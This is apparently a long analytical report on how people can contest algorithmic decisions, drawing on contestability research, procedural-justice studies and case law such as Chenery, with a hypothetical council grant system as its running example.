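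Muralidharan and Savulescu also argue that justifiability serves contestability better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings. By justifiability they mean an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. This will help someone decide whether to accept a correct refusal. But a wrong refusal can't be justified in this sense, and the applicant needs some way to find out that it is wrong. A letter that cites a specific rule and a specific fact lets her check both.

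Henin and Le Métayer also built a tool, Algocate, that generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the tool needs a complete logical statement of the relevant norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. A council could write these down for an income limit, but it would struggle to do so for a choice between relieving a family's hardship and protecting a historic building.

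Real disputes are also less orderly than an exchange of arguments. Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues on dozens of cases in which operators denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information or delayed. He stresses that someone must have the power to compel an answer and settle the dispute, and he doesn't think AI systems should judge challenges to their own decisions. He recommends that people contest decisions in groups, since a union or a charity can sustain a long dispute that one applicant can't.

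### Four levels of contestability

Suppose a challenger accepts the decision-maker's norms and argues only that it got her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal account, based on comparing three decisions, of what she would have to show.

The decision-maker cares about some property that it can't observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant has the property and 0 if she doesn't. The normatively correct decision, *d\**, matches *y*. "Normatively" means by the decision-maker's own principles, which need not be morally good.

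Since nobody can observe *y*, the decision-maker relies on features of the applicant, *x*, such as her income and debts. People with those features have some true probability, *p(x)*, of having the property. The decision-maker picks a threshold, τ, and the epistemically correct decision, *d(x)*, is yes if *p(x)* is above τ. A bank that does this accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid.

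But the decision-maker doesn't know the true probability either. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and a file of recorded features, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. The actual decision, *d̂(x̃)*, is yes if the estimate for the recorded features is above the threshold. The four levels describe different ways the actual decision or the model can be wrong.

| Level | What is wrong | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
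| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the applicant's actual situation | *d̂(x̃)* ≠ *d\** |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what her true features warrant | *d̂(x̃)* ≠ *d(x)* |
| Somewhere contestability | The system would make a wrong decision about someone with similar features | *d̂* ≠ *d* for some nearby features |
| Somewhere inaccuracy (or local inaccuracy) | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar features | *p̂* ≠ *p* for some nearby features |

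An applicant who establishes normative or epistemic contestability has shown that the decision about her is wrong, and a decision-maker that follows its own principles should reverse it. The two lower levels show only that there is a related mistake. Most predictive models make some mistakes, so this is weak evidence that any particular decision is wrong.

### One refused grant at each level

Suppose the council's policy is to pay for a new roof if the old one would otherwise fail within a year. System A estimates the probability of failure from the application file, and the council pays if the estimate is above 50%. Owen's roof is 20 years old. The system estimates a 42% chance that it will fail and refuses his application.

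Owen obtains an explanation from LIME, a widely used method that makes many slightly altered copies of a file, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The explanation shows that an older roof lowers the estimate among files like his, which is absurd, since roofs don't get safer with age. If the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be inaccurate for some files like his. But Owen's true probability might be 35%, in which case his estimate of 42% is inaccurate and the refusal is still correct.

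Owen then learns from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have paid if his roof had been 19 years old instead of 20. He reasons that one year can't justify a different answer. If he is right, the system decides at least one of the two cases wrongly, and he has reached somewhere contestability. But the mistake may be in the hypothetical case, where the system would pay for the younger roof. Sudden changes can also be legitimate. The council's income limit, for instance, has to be set somewhere, and a household one pound above it can't fairly complain that a household one pound below it is treated differently.

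Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts support no stronger conclusion. In one of their counterexamples, the threshold is 50% and a faulty model refuses someone whose true probability is 20%. The model would accept her if her true probability were slightly above 25%, so it treats two similar people differently, but its decision about her is correct.

They also trained a deliberately complex model on 1,000 German credit records. It rejected one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382, even though asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower. The example shows how strange these conflicts can look, but the model was poor. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

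Explanation methods describe how a model's output varies with its input. They don't indicate whether the output is true, so Owen has to judge that himself. His intuitions are about pairs of cases, such as that two cases should get the same result or that one should score at least as high as the other. When the model violates one of these intuitions, he can therefore conclude that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one.

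The paper also places a third method, Anchors, at the level of somewhere contestability. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to determine the model's decision in similar cases. The applicant compares it with a rule about what ought to be enough. The paper seems too pessimistic here. If the council has a sound rule that every house with a collapsed chimney gets a grant, and Owen's chimney has collapsed, the refusal is wrong in Owen's own case. The paper's counterexample avoids this result only because its rule covers neighbouring cases and not the applicant's own. Owen can show the error with only the rule and the refusal, so he doesn't need the anchor. This supports Henin and Le Métayer, since a published norm gives him a stronger case than a description of the model does.

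Owen can also reach epistemic contestability by finding a mistake in his file. Suppose it records a 2024 roof repair that was actually done next door. An officer corrects the entry and reruns the system, and the estimate rises to 63%. The council can now hardly defend the refusal without saying that its own model is unreliable. Owen needed to see his data and have somebody rerun the system, but he didn't need an explanation of how it works.

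Normative contestability concerns whether the roof will actually fail. Suppose that Owen's file contains no errors and that 42% is the right estimate of the chance of failure given its contents. A roofer then finds rotten rafters, which the application form didn't cover, and with that information the chance of failure is 90%. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. The idea relies on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. The rafters prove only that the decision is wrong relative to a larger set of features, but that is usually the closest anyone can get to proving that it is wrong about the future. If the rafters were sound and the roof blew off in a freak storm, the refusal would be normatively incorrect, but Owen would have had no way to contest it beforehand.

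The paper also proves that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes ideal models, whereas applicants to a real council would select evidence that helps their case. The council would also need somebody to judge the roofer's report, because System A has no place to enter it. The result is still encouraging for overseers who are less able than their executor, because a surveyor who would do worse than System A on the same file may do better once she has seen the rafters.

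### When equally accurate models disagree

The remaining route to epistemic contestability relies on the fact that a developer could have built the system differently. Training a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers training starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

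Suppose the developer trains 100 versions of System A, all about equally accurate, and 60 of them refuse Owen while 40 would pay. If paying is correct, 60 versions are wrong about him, and if refusing is correct, 40 are. So a version picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about Owen. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, if the file contains no mistakes, the chance of error is at least the share of versions in the smaller group.

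The theorem concerns only the chance of picking a bad version, before anyone knows which version the council will use. Once a version has refused Owen, the refusal is either right or wrong, and the split between the versions doesn't determine which. If 95 versions would have paid and the council happened to pick one of the other five, the guaranteed chance of error would be only 5%, even though Owen's complaint would be much stronger than before.

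Comparing two versions gives a more useful figure. Suppose each gets 200 of the 10,000 applications wrong. They could disagree about as many as 400, and each must be right on exactly half of the files where they disagree, because otherwise their totals of mistakes would differ. So System A decides 98% of all applications correctly, but only half of those on which the other version disagrees. That average covers wrongful payments as well as wrongful refusals, so it isn't quite the probability that Owen's refusal is wrong, but it gives the council a good reason to look at his case again.

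For almost any applicant near the threshold, a developer who trains enough versions will probably find one that favours them. The paper therefore requires the versions to be a random sample, chosen without reference to the applicant. Training and checking them would cost money, but the council could do it without understanding any of the versions, so opacity does not justify leaving applicants with no basis for an argument.

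### Reopening a case and overturning it

How strong the evidence must be depends on what the challenger is asking for. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes a triggering standard, which requires evidence that justifies a review, from an overturn standard, which requires evidence that justifies reversing the decision. The paper adopts the triggering standard. It defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that someone revoke a decision, and it counts demands for review or correction as demands to revoke.

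This definition is narrower than some others. Alfrink et al. call a system contestable if it is open to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. The definition here covers only a layperson's challenge to a past decision about herself, and it concerns information, not the institutions that would hear the challenge.

The lower levels might have some use under the triggering standard. If System A would pay for a 19-year-old roof but not a 20-year-old one, an officer could reasonably want to look at Owen's file. But if any nearby error were enough to trigger a review, the council would have to review almost everything. Disagreement between equally accurate versions seems a better trigger because it picks out the doubtful cases.

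The two papers differ more sharply over grounds that should never count. Suppose System A would have paid Owen if his surname had been different. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* treats this as a basis for revoking the decision, whether or not his roof is sound. In the four-level account, it matters only if the decision is also incorrect, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside. So only the broader conception of error allows someone to contest a correct decision made on an improper ground.

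Finding the right counterfactual is hard, though. A firm's model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Someone who checked race and sex separately would miss this. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. The firm is also the applicant's opponent in the dispute, and can choose to give her an explanation that is true but useless.

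Even a relevant counterfactual may mean little to someone without specialist knowledge. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue makes sense in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But the man has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the link doesn't apply to him. He can argue this only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

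The paper therefore proposes letting people ask a model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows which questions to ask. The number of questions would need a limit, since enough answers could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. For simple data errors, the paper recommends showing people their file and asking whether it is correct, which takes much less work.

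### What the record must contain

None of this is possible unless the council has kept the right information. *Record Sufficiency* lists ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, seven of which matter for a challenge. For Owen's refusal, the record would have to include:

- what he applied for
- the material that the system used
- who or what made the decision
- the rule and how the system applied it
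- what the refusal covers and how long it lasts
- any conditions that must remain true for it to stand
- where he can challenge it, and on what grounds

The four-level account suggests keeping more than this. The council needs the exact version of the system that refused Owen so that it can correct an entry and run the system again. A developer might overwrite that version at the next update unless it is kept. The evidence about Owen's rafters can't be in the record, so he needs a way to add it.

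Existing records often lack the information needed to contest a decision. Online platforms in the EU must give reasons when they remove content or restrict accounts, and they submit these statements to a public database. *Record Sufficiency* finds that the database's format has no dedicated field for four of the ten answers, including how to challenge the decision. In a sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms, only two used free text to supply any of the four, and 18 did not explain in free text why the item broke the rule. A language model coded the statements and the paper's author checked the coding, so the exact counts are provisional. The platforms may also tell users elsewhere how to appeal.

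A complete record may also be false. It could list the income limit as the reason when the system relied on the street, and nobody could discover this by checking the record alone. A challenger who suspects this needs other evidence, such as the result of rerunning the system with a different address.

### Being heard when the result will not change

So far, this report has treated contesting a decision as a way to correct it. Contestability, as defined earlier, requires a real chance that the decision will change. But people may also want to be heard when there is no such chance, and psychologists have tested whether being heard still matters to them then.

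In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in which 179 undergraduates received a goal for how much work to complete on a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others could give it only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Students' sense of control over the goal accounted for only part of the effect of speaking.

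So people seem to value being heard for more than its effect on the result. But the study measured how fair the procedure seemed to students with little at stake, not whether a family would accept losing a grant.

Later research on acceptance is less favourable to procedures. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues tested the main variables together in scenario-based and field experiments. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept decisions, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. The researchers conclude that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance by changing their procedures.

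A favourable outcome isn't the same as a right one, so this finding doesn't support the outcome-based view. A household will be delighted if System A wrongly pays it and disappointed if System A correctly refuses it. If acceptance were the aim, the council should approve everyone. But the finding does undermine the hope that an appeals office will reconcile most refused households to the decision.

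In seven studies of attitudes toward AI, published in 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that their 2,475 participants consistently valued interpretability, and thought it more important when stakes were high and resources were scarce. But when participants had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, especially under those same conditions. Home repair grants are scarce and important to those who need them, so many of these participants would probably choose System A.

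However, interpretability differs from the power to contest. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated the two in a study of 267 people who read about loan decisions. Explanations improved people's views of how well the lender had informed them, and contestability improved their views of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. People may therefore want a way to appeal even when they have an explanation, although being refused a loan is very different from reading about a refusal.

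### What people feel and what they are owed

These experiments can show that people like to be heard, but not that anyone owes them a hearing. In *Procedural Justice and the Law* (2018), Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie argue that people are owed one. They hold that fair procedures are valuable for more than the accurate results they produce. On their relational account, the way an authority treats someone expresses a view of her standing. Officials who let her speak and take what she says seriously recognise her as a person whose perspective counts. If they decide her case without doing this, they can wrong her even when the decision is right.

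Suppose an employer has a clear video of a worker taking money from the till. It fires her without a word, and nothing she could have said would have changed the decision. Many people would still think the employer should have let her speak, and their reason can't be that hearing her would have made the decision more accurate.

A critic could reply that people feel this way because videos are sometimes misleading, and a habit of listening prevents mistakes in the long run. That probably explains some of the intuition, but not all of it, because the worker seems to have her own complaint about how the employer treated her, separate from the risk to other people.

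A hearing less clearly expresses respect when the authority has already made up its mind. The students who spoke after the experimenter had set the goal rated the procedure as fairer, but a council that invited objections it had no intention of reading would insult its applicants. Meyerson and Mackenzie's argument supports a hearing at which somebody would change the decision if given good reason, even if good reason is very unlikely to appear, and such a hearing is close to contestability in the full sense. The argument gives little support to a hearing that could not change the decision, however satisfied people feel afterwards.

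We therefore need to separate felt legitimacy from actual legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* deliberately studies the felt kind, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. On this definition, an AI system could be entirely benevolent and still face a legitimacy crisis. The paper recommends accessible challenges, impartial review and effective remedies partly because they help people to recognise authority as rightful. This recognition matters because people who reject an authority may refuse to cooperate with it. But the belief that power is exercised rightfully can be mistaken, and Pettit, like Meyerson and Mackenzie, asks what would make it true.

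An institution can gain one kind of legitimacy without the other. If the council opened a friendly appeals office that always upheld System A, applicants might feel better but still be unable to change a decision. If it set up a rigorous appeals panel but mentioned it only on the last page of a long form, decisions would be more open to challenge but few people would feel any difference. The friendly office would score better on satisfaction surveys. To find out whether applicants can really contest a refusal, the council would have to check what happens to appeals that deserve to succeed, for instance by submitting test cases with known errors and counting how many the office corrects.

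## What courts do when a right result rests on wrong or missing grounds

An applicant whose appeal to the council's appeals office fails may go to court. The judges may find that the council reached the right decision on bad grounds. They must then either uphold the decision or make the council decide again. American courts choose differently depending on who made the decision.

### A tax bill with three explanations

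In 1929 a shareholder named Gowran received preferred shares as a dividend, and about three months later the company bought them from him for $53,371.50. The US tax commissioner demanded another $5,831.67 in tax, but the justification kept changing. The commissioner first treated the company's purchase as a taxable dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals upheld the demand for a different reason, that receiving the shares was itself taxable. Before an appeals court, the government added that the whole price was income because the shares had cost Gowran nothing.

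In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Board's theory, accepted the newest one and ruled for the government. It applied a settled rule that an appeals court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court gave a wrong reason for it. It also let Gowran ask for a chance to prove further facts, since nobody had raised the newest theory when he first presented his evidence.

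The rule is close to the outcome-based view, and it suits the question the justices had to answer. The tax someone owes follows from the statute and the facts, so the justices could work it out themselves.

### Why agencies must rely on the reasons they gave

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943) concerned a less mechanical decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had to approve a utility company's plan to reorganise. While successive plans were before the SEC, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. The fourth plan would have converted these into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it let the managers recover only what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles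 that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

The Court found that those principles didn't forbid what the managers had done. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better reason for the order, arguing that managers start a reorganisation and largely control it, and that the SEC had the experience to judge the dangers this created. The majority accepted that the SEC could have acted on such grounds, but it hadn't, so the order could not stand. A court must measure an agency's action by what the agency did, "not by what it might have done".

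Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the opinion, left the *Gowran* rule in place for lower courts. If an appeals court can supply the correct legal ground, he said, it would be wasteful to send the case back to have the lower court repeat its decision. But Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to decide what was "fair and equitable" to investors. If the judges had upheld the order on the lawyers' new ground, they would have made a policy decision that nobody at the SEC had made. Frankfurter compared this to a case that depends on a fact only a jury may find, where an appeals court can't make the finding if the jury hasn't.

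He also argued that courts need to know an agency's grounds before they can review its decision. A court must leave the decision alone if the agency exercised judgement within its own field, even if the judges would have decided differently, but must correct the agency if it misread the law. The same order could result from either, so the court can't tell which happened without knowing the grounds.

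Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough, and that the Court was merely making the agency "use more words". He warned that if judges insisted on detailed findings, agencies would be overwhelmed by trivial details and judges could quietly interfere with policy.

Later events seemed to support him. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result in a new opinion that drew on its experience with reorganisations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers didn't get their profit even though they had won in 1943.

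Those four years were worthwhile even though the result stayed the same, because the SEC's reason for it had changed. In its first order, the SEC claimed to be following a rule that judges had made. In its second, it took responsibility for its own judgement that managers should not profit from buying shares during a reorganisation, even if they have done nothing dishonest, because their interests conflict with those of other investors. Congress and the industry could now argue with the SEC about that judgement.

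Suppose officers in the grant scheme refuse to fund repairs to a Georgian terrace because they wrongly believe the law bars grants for historic buildings. In court, the council's lawyer argues that poorer families needed the money more. That may be true, but the officers never made that comparison. Under the *Chenery* rule, they would have to make it now, even if everyone expected them to refuse again.

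American law sometimes applies the right-result rule to officials as well as courts, so the difference is not simply that it trusts courts and distrusts agencies. The *Gowran* opinion applied the rule to the tax commissioner, who had no discretion over how much Gowran owed, whereas the SEC had a great deal of discretion over what was fair. But the law does not hold every body with discretion to its stated reasons. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never gave. Legislators have more discretion than any agency, but voters chose them and can remove them.

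### Errors that make no difference

Some critics find the rule too rigid. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the Court's basic mistake was to make the rule categorical, because relying on reasons that an agency supplies later is sometimes sensible. An existing principle of American law lends some support to a more flexible rule. In 1946, three years after the first *Chenery* decision, Congress told courts reviewing agencies to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error. In ordinary civil cases, this rule stops a court from overturning a judgment because of a harmless mistake.

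The two principles conflicted in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in April 2025. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans would be "critical" to their applications, but it then turned down several companies without considering the plans. The FDA argued that this did no harm because it had since read very similar plans from other companies and turned those companies down too.

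A lower court had ruled that an agency can avoid deciding a case again only when the law requires it to reach the same result. That exception would cover a household whose income is over the council's limit, since the officers would have to refuse it whatever mistakes they had made. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the exception too narrow. It said that sending a case back is also pointless when the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. But the Court was also wary of the FDA's argument, and endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's view that a court should generally send a case back even if it sees a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by other reasoning. It left the "vexing problem" of reconciling the two principles unresolved.

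The law professor Nicholas Bagley thinks courts should excuse more agency errors. In Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA*, he says that appeals courts already excuse some, most often in immigration and disability cases where the evidence strongly supports the result. He doubts that excusing more would make agencies careless, because officials would be foolish to count on a court upholding a defective decision years later.

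Bagley may be right about the incentives, but that doesn't settle whether a judge should be making the decision. He acknowledges that the original decisions in these immigration and disability cases are sometimes poor. A judge who upholds one because the file supports it may be the first person to consider the file properly.

### The British test

English judges have long been able to refuse a remedy when a lawful decision would inevitably have had the same outcome. Parliament went further in the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, which added section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. The High Court must now refuse relief if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the conduct she complains of. If the public body asks, the court must consider that question before it lets the case proceed. Judges can make an exception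 for reasons of "exceptional public interest", but they must certify it.

Section 31(2A) is the nearest thing in these examples to an outcome-based rule for public bodies, but its test is whether the outcome would have been the same, not whether it was right. If an official would lawfully have made the same unwise choice, the applicant gets no remedy, even if she deserved a better decision.

The test also requires judges to forecast the result of a lawful decision. The Act doesn't define "highly likely" as a percentage, but if it meant 90% and judges estimated the chances perfectly, ten of every hundred people who lost their remedy at that threshold would have got a different result from a lawful decision. Nobody would identify those ten, because the new decisions would never be made.

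A recent case shows how cautious courts must be when predicting what an official would have decided. Ms Hippolyte's parent belonged to the Windrush generation, people who moved to Britain from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries in the decades after the Second World War. She applied to stay in Britain permanently under a scheme for such families, and the Home Office refused because she hadn't lived there continuously. As Jackson explains in *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, the High Court found the refusal unlawful because the Home Secretary had the power to waive the requirement and never considered using it. The court still refused a remedy because it thought the Home Secretary would very probably have decided not to waive it.

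In 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. The Home Secretary had produced no evidence of how she would have used her discretion, so the High Court had been guessing. According to Jackson, the judges said the test will often be difficult or impossible to pass when an official hasn't exercised a discretion at all. Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of "no substantial difference" finding* (2025) adds that a public body will normally need a witness statement to pass it. So even under a statute that favours outcomes, English judges have come close to Frankfurter's position on discretionary decisions.

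Software makes the forecast easier in one respect, because the council can correct a wrong entry and rerun System A, as it did for Owen, whereas nobody can rerun an official's deliberations. If the result stays the same, the council has good evidence that the mistake was harmless. But if the council's mistake was failing to consider an exception to the rules, a rerun would only apply the same rules again.

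### Hopeless cases that turn out otherwise

The English judge Robert Megarry gave the classic reply to the argument that a hearing would have made no difference. In *John v Rees*, a 1969 case about a dispute within a local Labour Party, he said that anyone who works in the law knows of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". People had answered charges that looked unanswerable and explained conduct that looked inexplicable, and discussion had changed minds that seemed fixed.

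Megarry's argument is about accuracy. A judge who calls a case hopeless has usually heard only one side of it, and a hearing would have supplied the missing evidence. Owen's rotten rafters were evidence of this kind, and an officer would have been confident in refusing him partly because the officer had not asked.

The argument doesn't establish how often hopeless cases succeed. Lawyers remember the surprises and forget the hundreds of cases that went as expected. A council that reheard every refusal would also spend money it could have used on roofs. But Megarry also asked people not to underestimate the resentment of someone who learns that others have decided against her without giving her a chance to influence them, and that point holds however rarely hopeless cases succeed.

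### Trustees who may keep their reasons to themselves

In some relationships, the law lets people make important decisions for others without explaining them. The leading English case on trustees is *Re Londonderry's Settlement*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1964. The trustees of a family trust had discretion over how to divide its money. The daughter of the man who set up the trust was unhappy with the amounts they proposed to pay and asked for documents recording their discussions. The court held that trustees don't have to tell beneficiaries their reasons for using such discretion as they do, and that she couldn't get those reasons indirectly by asking for the minutes.

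The judges were thinking of families, where trustees may have to consider that one child drinks or that another has a rich husband. If trustees had to write this down for everyone to read, they would cause quarrels and few people would agree to serve.

Trustees deal with other people's money, yet they can refuse to explain what may be their most important decisions. This is awkward for Waldron's claim that agents owe their clients an account whenever the clients ask for one. But the law gives beneficiaries other protections. They can generally see the accounts and the documents that set out the trustees' powers. Trustees must act honestly, give real consideration to their decisions and use their powers only for their intended purposes. A court can overturn a decision that breaks these duties, remove the trustees and make them pay for losses personally. A beneficiary who sues may also get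 documents through the ordinary rules of litigation.

The person who created a trust usually chose the first trustees, often because he knew them and had confidence in their judgement. A town council has no comparable knowledge of System A's character. The council could publish accounts and limit the system's powers, but because System A has no assets, someone else would have to bear the personal liability.

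The rule also gives cautious trustees an incentive to say nothing, because a court can examine any reasons they volunteer and may find them bad. A council that sued over bad reasons but tolerated silence would give developers the same incentive, making System A safer to sell than System B.

### Juries that answer only yes or no

Juries send people to prison for decades without explaining why. In 2004 a Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a politician. The jury answered 32 questions about the defendants, only four of them about Taxquet. From those four answers he could learn that he had been found guilty, but not which evidence had persuaded the jurors.

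In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors don't have to give reasons, but that a fair trial requires that the accused and the public can understand the verdict. The court said that safeguards could make this possible, including the judge's directions to the jury on the law and the evidence, precise questions for the jury to answer, and a right of appeal. Belgium lost because the questions about Taxquet were too general and he could not appeal on the facts.

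Other features of a jury trial also serve some of the same purposes as reasons. The defendant hears the evidence in open court and can answer it before the verdict. The jurors are ordinary citizens with no stake in the case, they must persuade one another, and their role ends with the trial. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that the law demands reasons mainly to restrain human judgement, and that jurors need not give them because deliberation restrains their judgement instead.

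System A has few of these features. It decides every application in the town, year after year, so an odd prejudice would keep affecting decisions, unlike a juror's, which affects only one case. Running several copies of the same model wouldn't reproduce a jury's deliberation either, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

The council could borrow the precise questions, though, and have System A answer whether the household's income is below the limit, whether the roof is likely to fail within a year and whether the applicant owns the house. Ordinary software would then award or refuse the grant based on the answers. System A still wouldn't explain how it reached them, but a refused applicant would know which answer led to the refusal and could challenge it with a payslip or a roofer's report. This wouldn't work as well for weighing hardship against heritage, because a single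 question would cover the whole decision.

### Could AI make procedure less necessary?

The *Chenery* rule is based on the assumption that courts can't observe an expert's thinking and so have to work from the record. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI may eventually weaken this assumption.

He traces American administrative law back to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Judges couldn't tell whether the experts had set the right freight rates, so they came to check instead whether the experts had kept a record, considered the evidence and given reasons. These procedural requirements multiplied over the next century. A recent revision of one number in an air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble.

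Caputo says this paperwork holds experts accountable for what they say they did rather than what they did. People often can't report accurately what influenced them, and officials learn to write documents that will survive review. Researchers can at least examine the inside of an AI model. They may learn how to train systems that reliably pursue a statute's objectives and how to verify which considerations a system used. Other AI systems could audit every decision instead of a small sample. Courts could then rely less on procedure and more on direct evidence of how the system decides.

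He calls this possibility speculative and says the techniques may never become reliable enough. He also thinks public participation and legitimacy would still require procedure. For now, he proposes that agencies keep a dossier on the purpose, testing and updates of each AI system they use, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly.

Caputo's "substance" includes much of what this report calls grounds, so he is not asking courts to adopt the outcome-based view. To show that a system used only legally relevant considerations, someone has to find out what it considered, and System A's 98% accuracy would not show that. He hopes inspection can replace the official's written account of her reasoning. If it worked, a court would have better evidence of the real grounds than any SEC opinion has provided.

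Even perfect evidence of the SEC's grounds would not have changed the result in *Chenery*, however. The agency was open about its reasons. It sincerely believed it was following judge-made principles but was mistaken about what they required.

Reliable training wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before anyone can train a system to pursue what is "fair and equitable", someone has to decide what that means for managers who buy shares during a reorganisation. An AI system might have correctly predicted in 1943 that the SEC, once it considered the matter properly, would treat the managers the same way, as it did in its second order. But the SEC hadn't yet made that judgement, which was Frankfurter's objection, and predicting it wouldn't have made anyone answerable for it.

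Caputo's partial answer is to require agencies to record the value choices built into their systems, such as how much weight each factor gets and which errors are tolerable. The *Chenery* opinion is compatible with this, since Frankfurter wrote that the case would have been very different if the SEC had drawn on its experience to issue a general rule and then applied it to the managers. By the same reasoning, the councillors could debate how much hardship should count against heritage, adopt a rule and leave System A to apply it. Evidence of accuracy would then be much more useful, because it could show how reliably System A applied the councillors' rule.

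If a court finds a flaw in an AI system that has decided millions of benefit claims, cancelling every decision would leave even people unaffected by the flaw unsure of their benefits. Caputo suggests that courts could often leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the problem. That is sensible, but it means that the more decisions a public body hands to one system, the more reluctant judges will be to undo them.

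### When a delegation calls for reasons

The seriousness of a decision doesn't explain when courts insist on reasons. A jury can return a murder verdict without giving reasons, but the SEC must give them even for a less serious decision, such as one about the price of a manager's shares. English common law has no general rule that public bodies must give reasons, although statutes and fairness often require them to. The GDPR and the EU AI Act also give individuals rights to ask for reasons.

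A court has more need of an official's reasons when she had discretion. If the law and the facts settle the answer, as they did for Gowran's tax, the court can check the result directly and has little need for her reasoning. But when she could lawfully have decided either way, there is no correct answer to compare with hers. The court can only ask whether she made the choice herself and stayed within her powers, and it needs to know her grounds to do that.

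Trustees and jurors also exercise discretion, so discretion alone doesn't explain why courts require agencies to give reasons. Courts excuse trustees and jurors because something else limits the danger of that discretion, such as personal liability, or a public trial in which the accused can answer the evidence first. An agency is a permanent body that decides case after case under a statute that limits what it may consider, and its officials are rarely personally liable for mistakes. A judge can often tell whether the agency has respected those limits only from the grounds it states.

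An AI executor that weighs competing values for a public body is much more like the SEC than a trustee or a jury. Superior ability wouldn't exempt it from disclosing its grounds. The justices accepted that the SEC understood utility reorganisations better than they did, which was partly why they refused to decide for it. They still required it to disclose its grounds, because deferring to an expert's judgement makes sense only if the expert has exercised it.

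## Whether an overseer can know that outcomes are right without seeing the grounds

So far we have assumed that the council knows System A is right 98% of the time. Since the system gives no reasons, a real council could find this out only by checking results. On Raz's account, the system's legitimacy depends on whether the council can find this out.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose officers redo 400 randomly chosen decisions, inspecting the houses and payslips themselves, and find that System A got eight wrong. They can be 95% confident that its error rate is between about 1% and 4%. This shows, without anyone knowing the system's grounds, that it makes fewer mistakes than System B, which is wrong 5% of the time. When a system makes thousands of similar decisions and each mistake does limited harm, overseers can fairly easily get the evidence that the outcome-based view requires.

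Showing that errors are extremely rare is much harder. If a system's error rate is *p* and reviewers check *n* independent cases, the probability that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they find none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

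By this rule, 3,000 cases without an error put an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the error rate. A bound of one in a million requires 3 million such cases, and at 10,000 applications a year the council would need 300 years to collect them. A single error would raise the number of cases required to about 4.7 million.

Nobody needs that much certainty about roof grants. But an AI system that controls the valves in a chemical plant might make millions of harmless adjustments and then one that kills people. An average error rate counts the fatal adjustment the same as a slightly wasteful one, and a sample of a few thousand adjustments probably won't include it.

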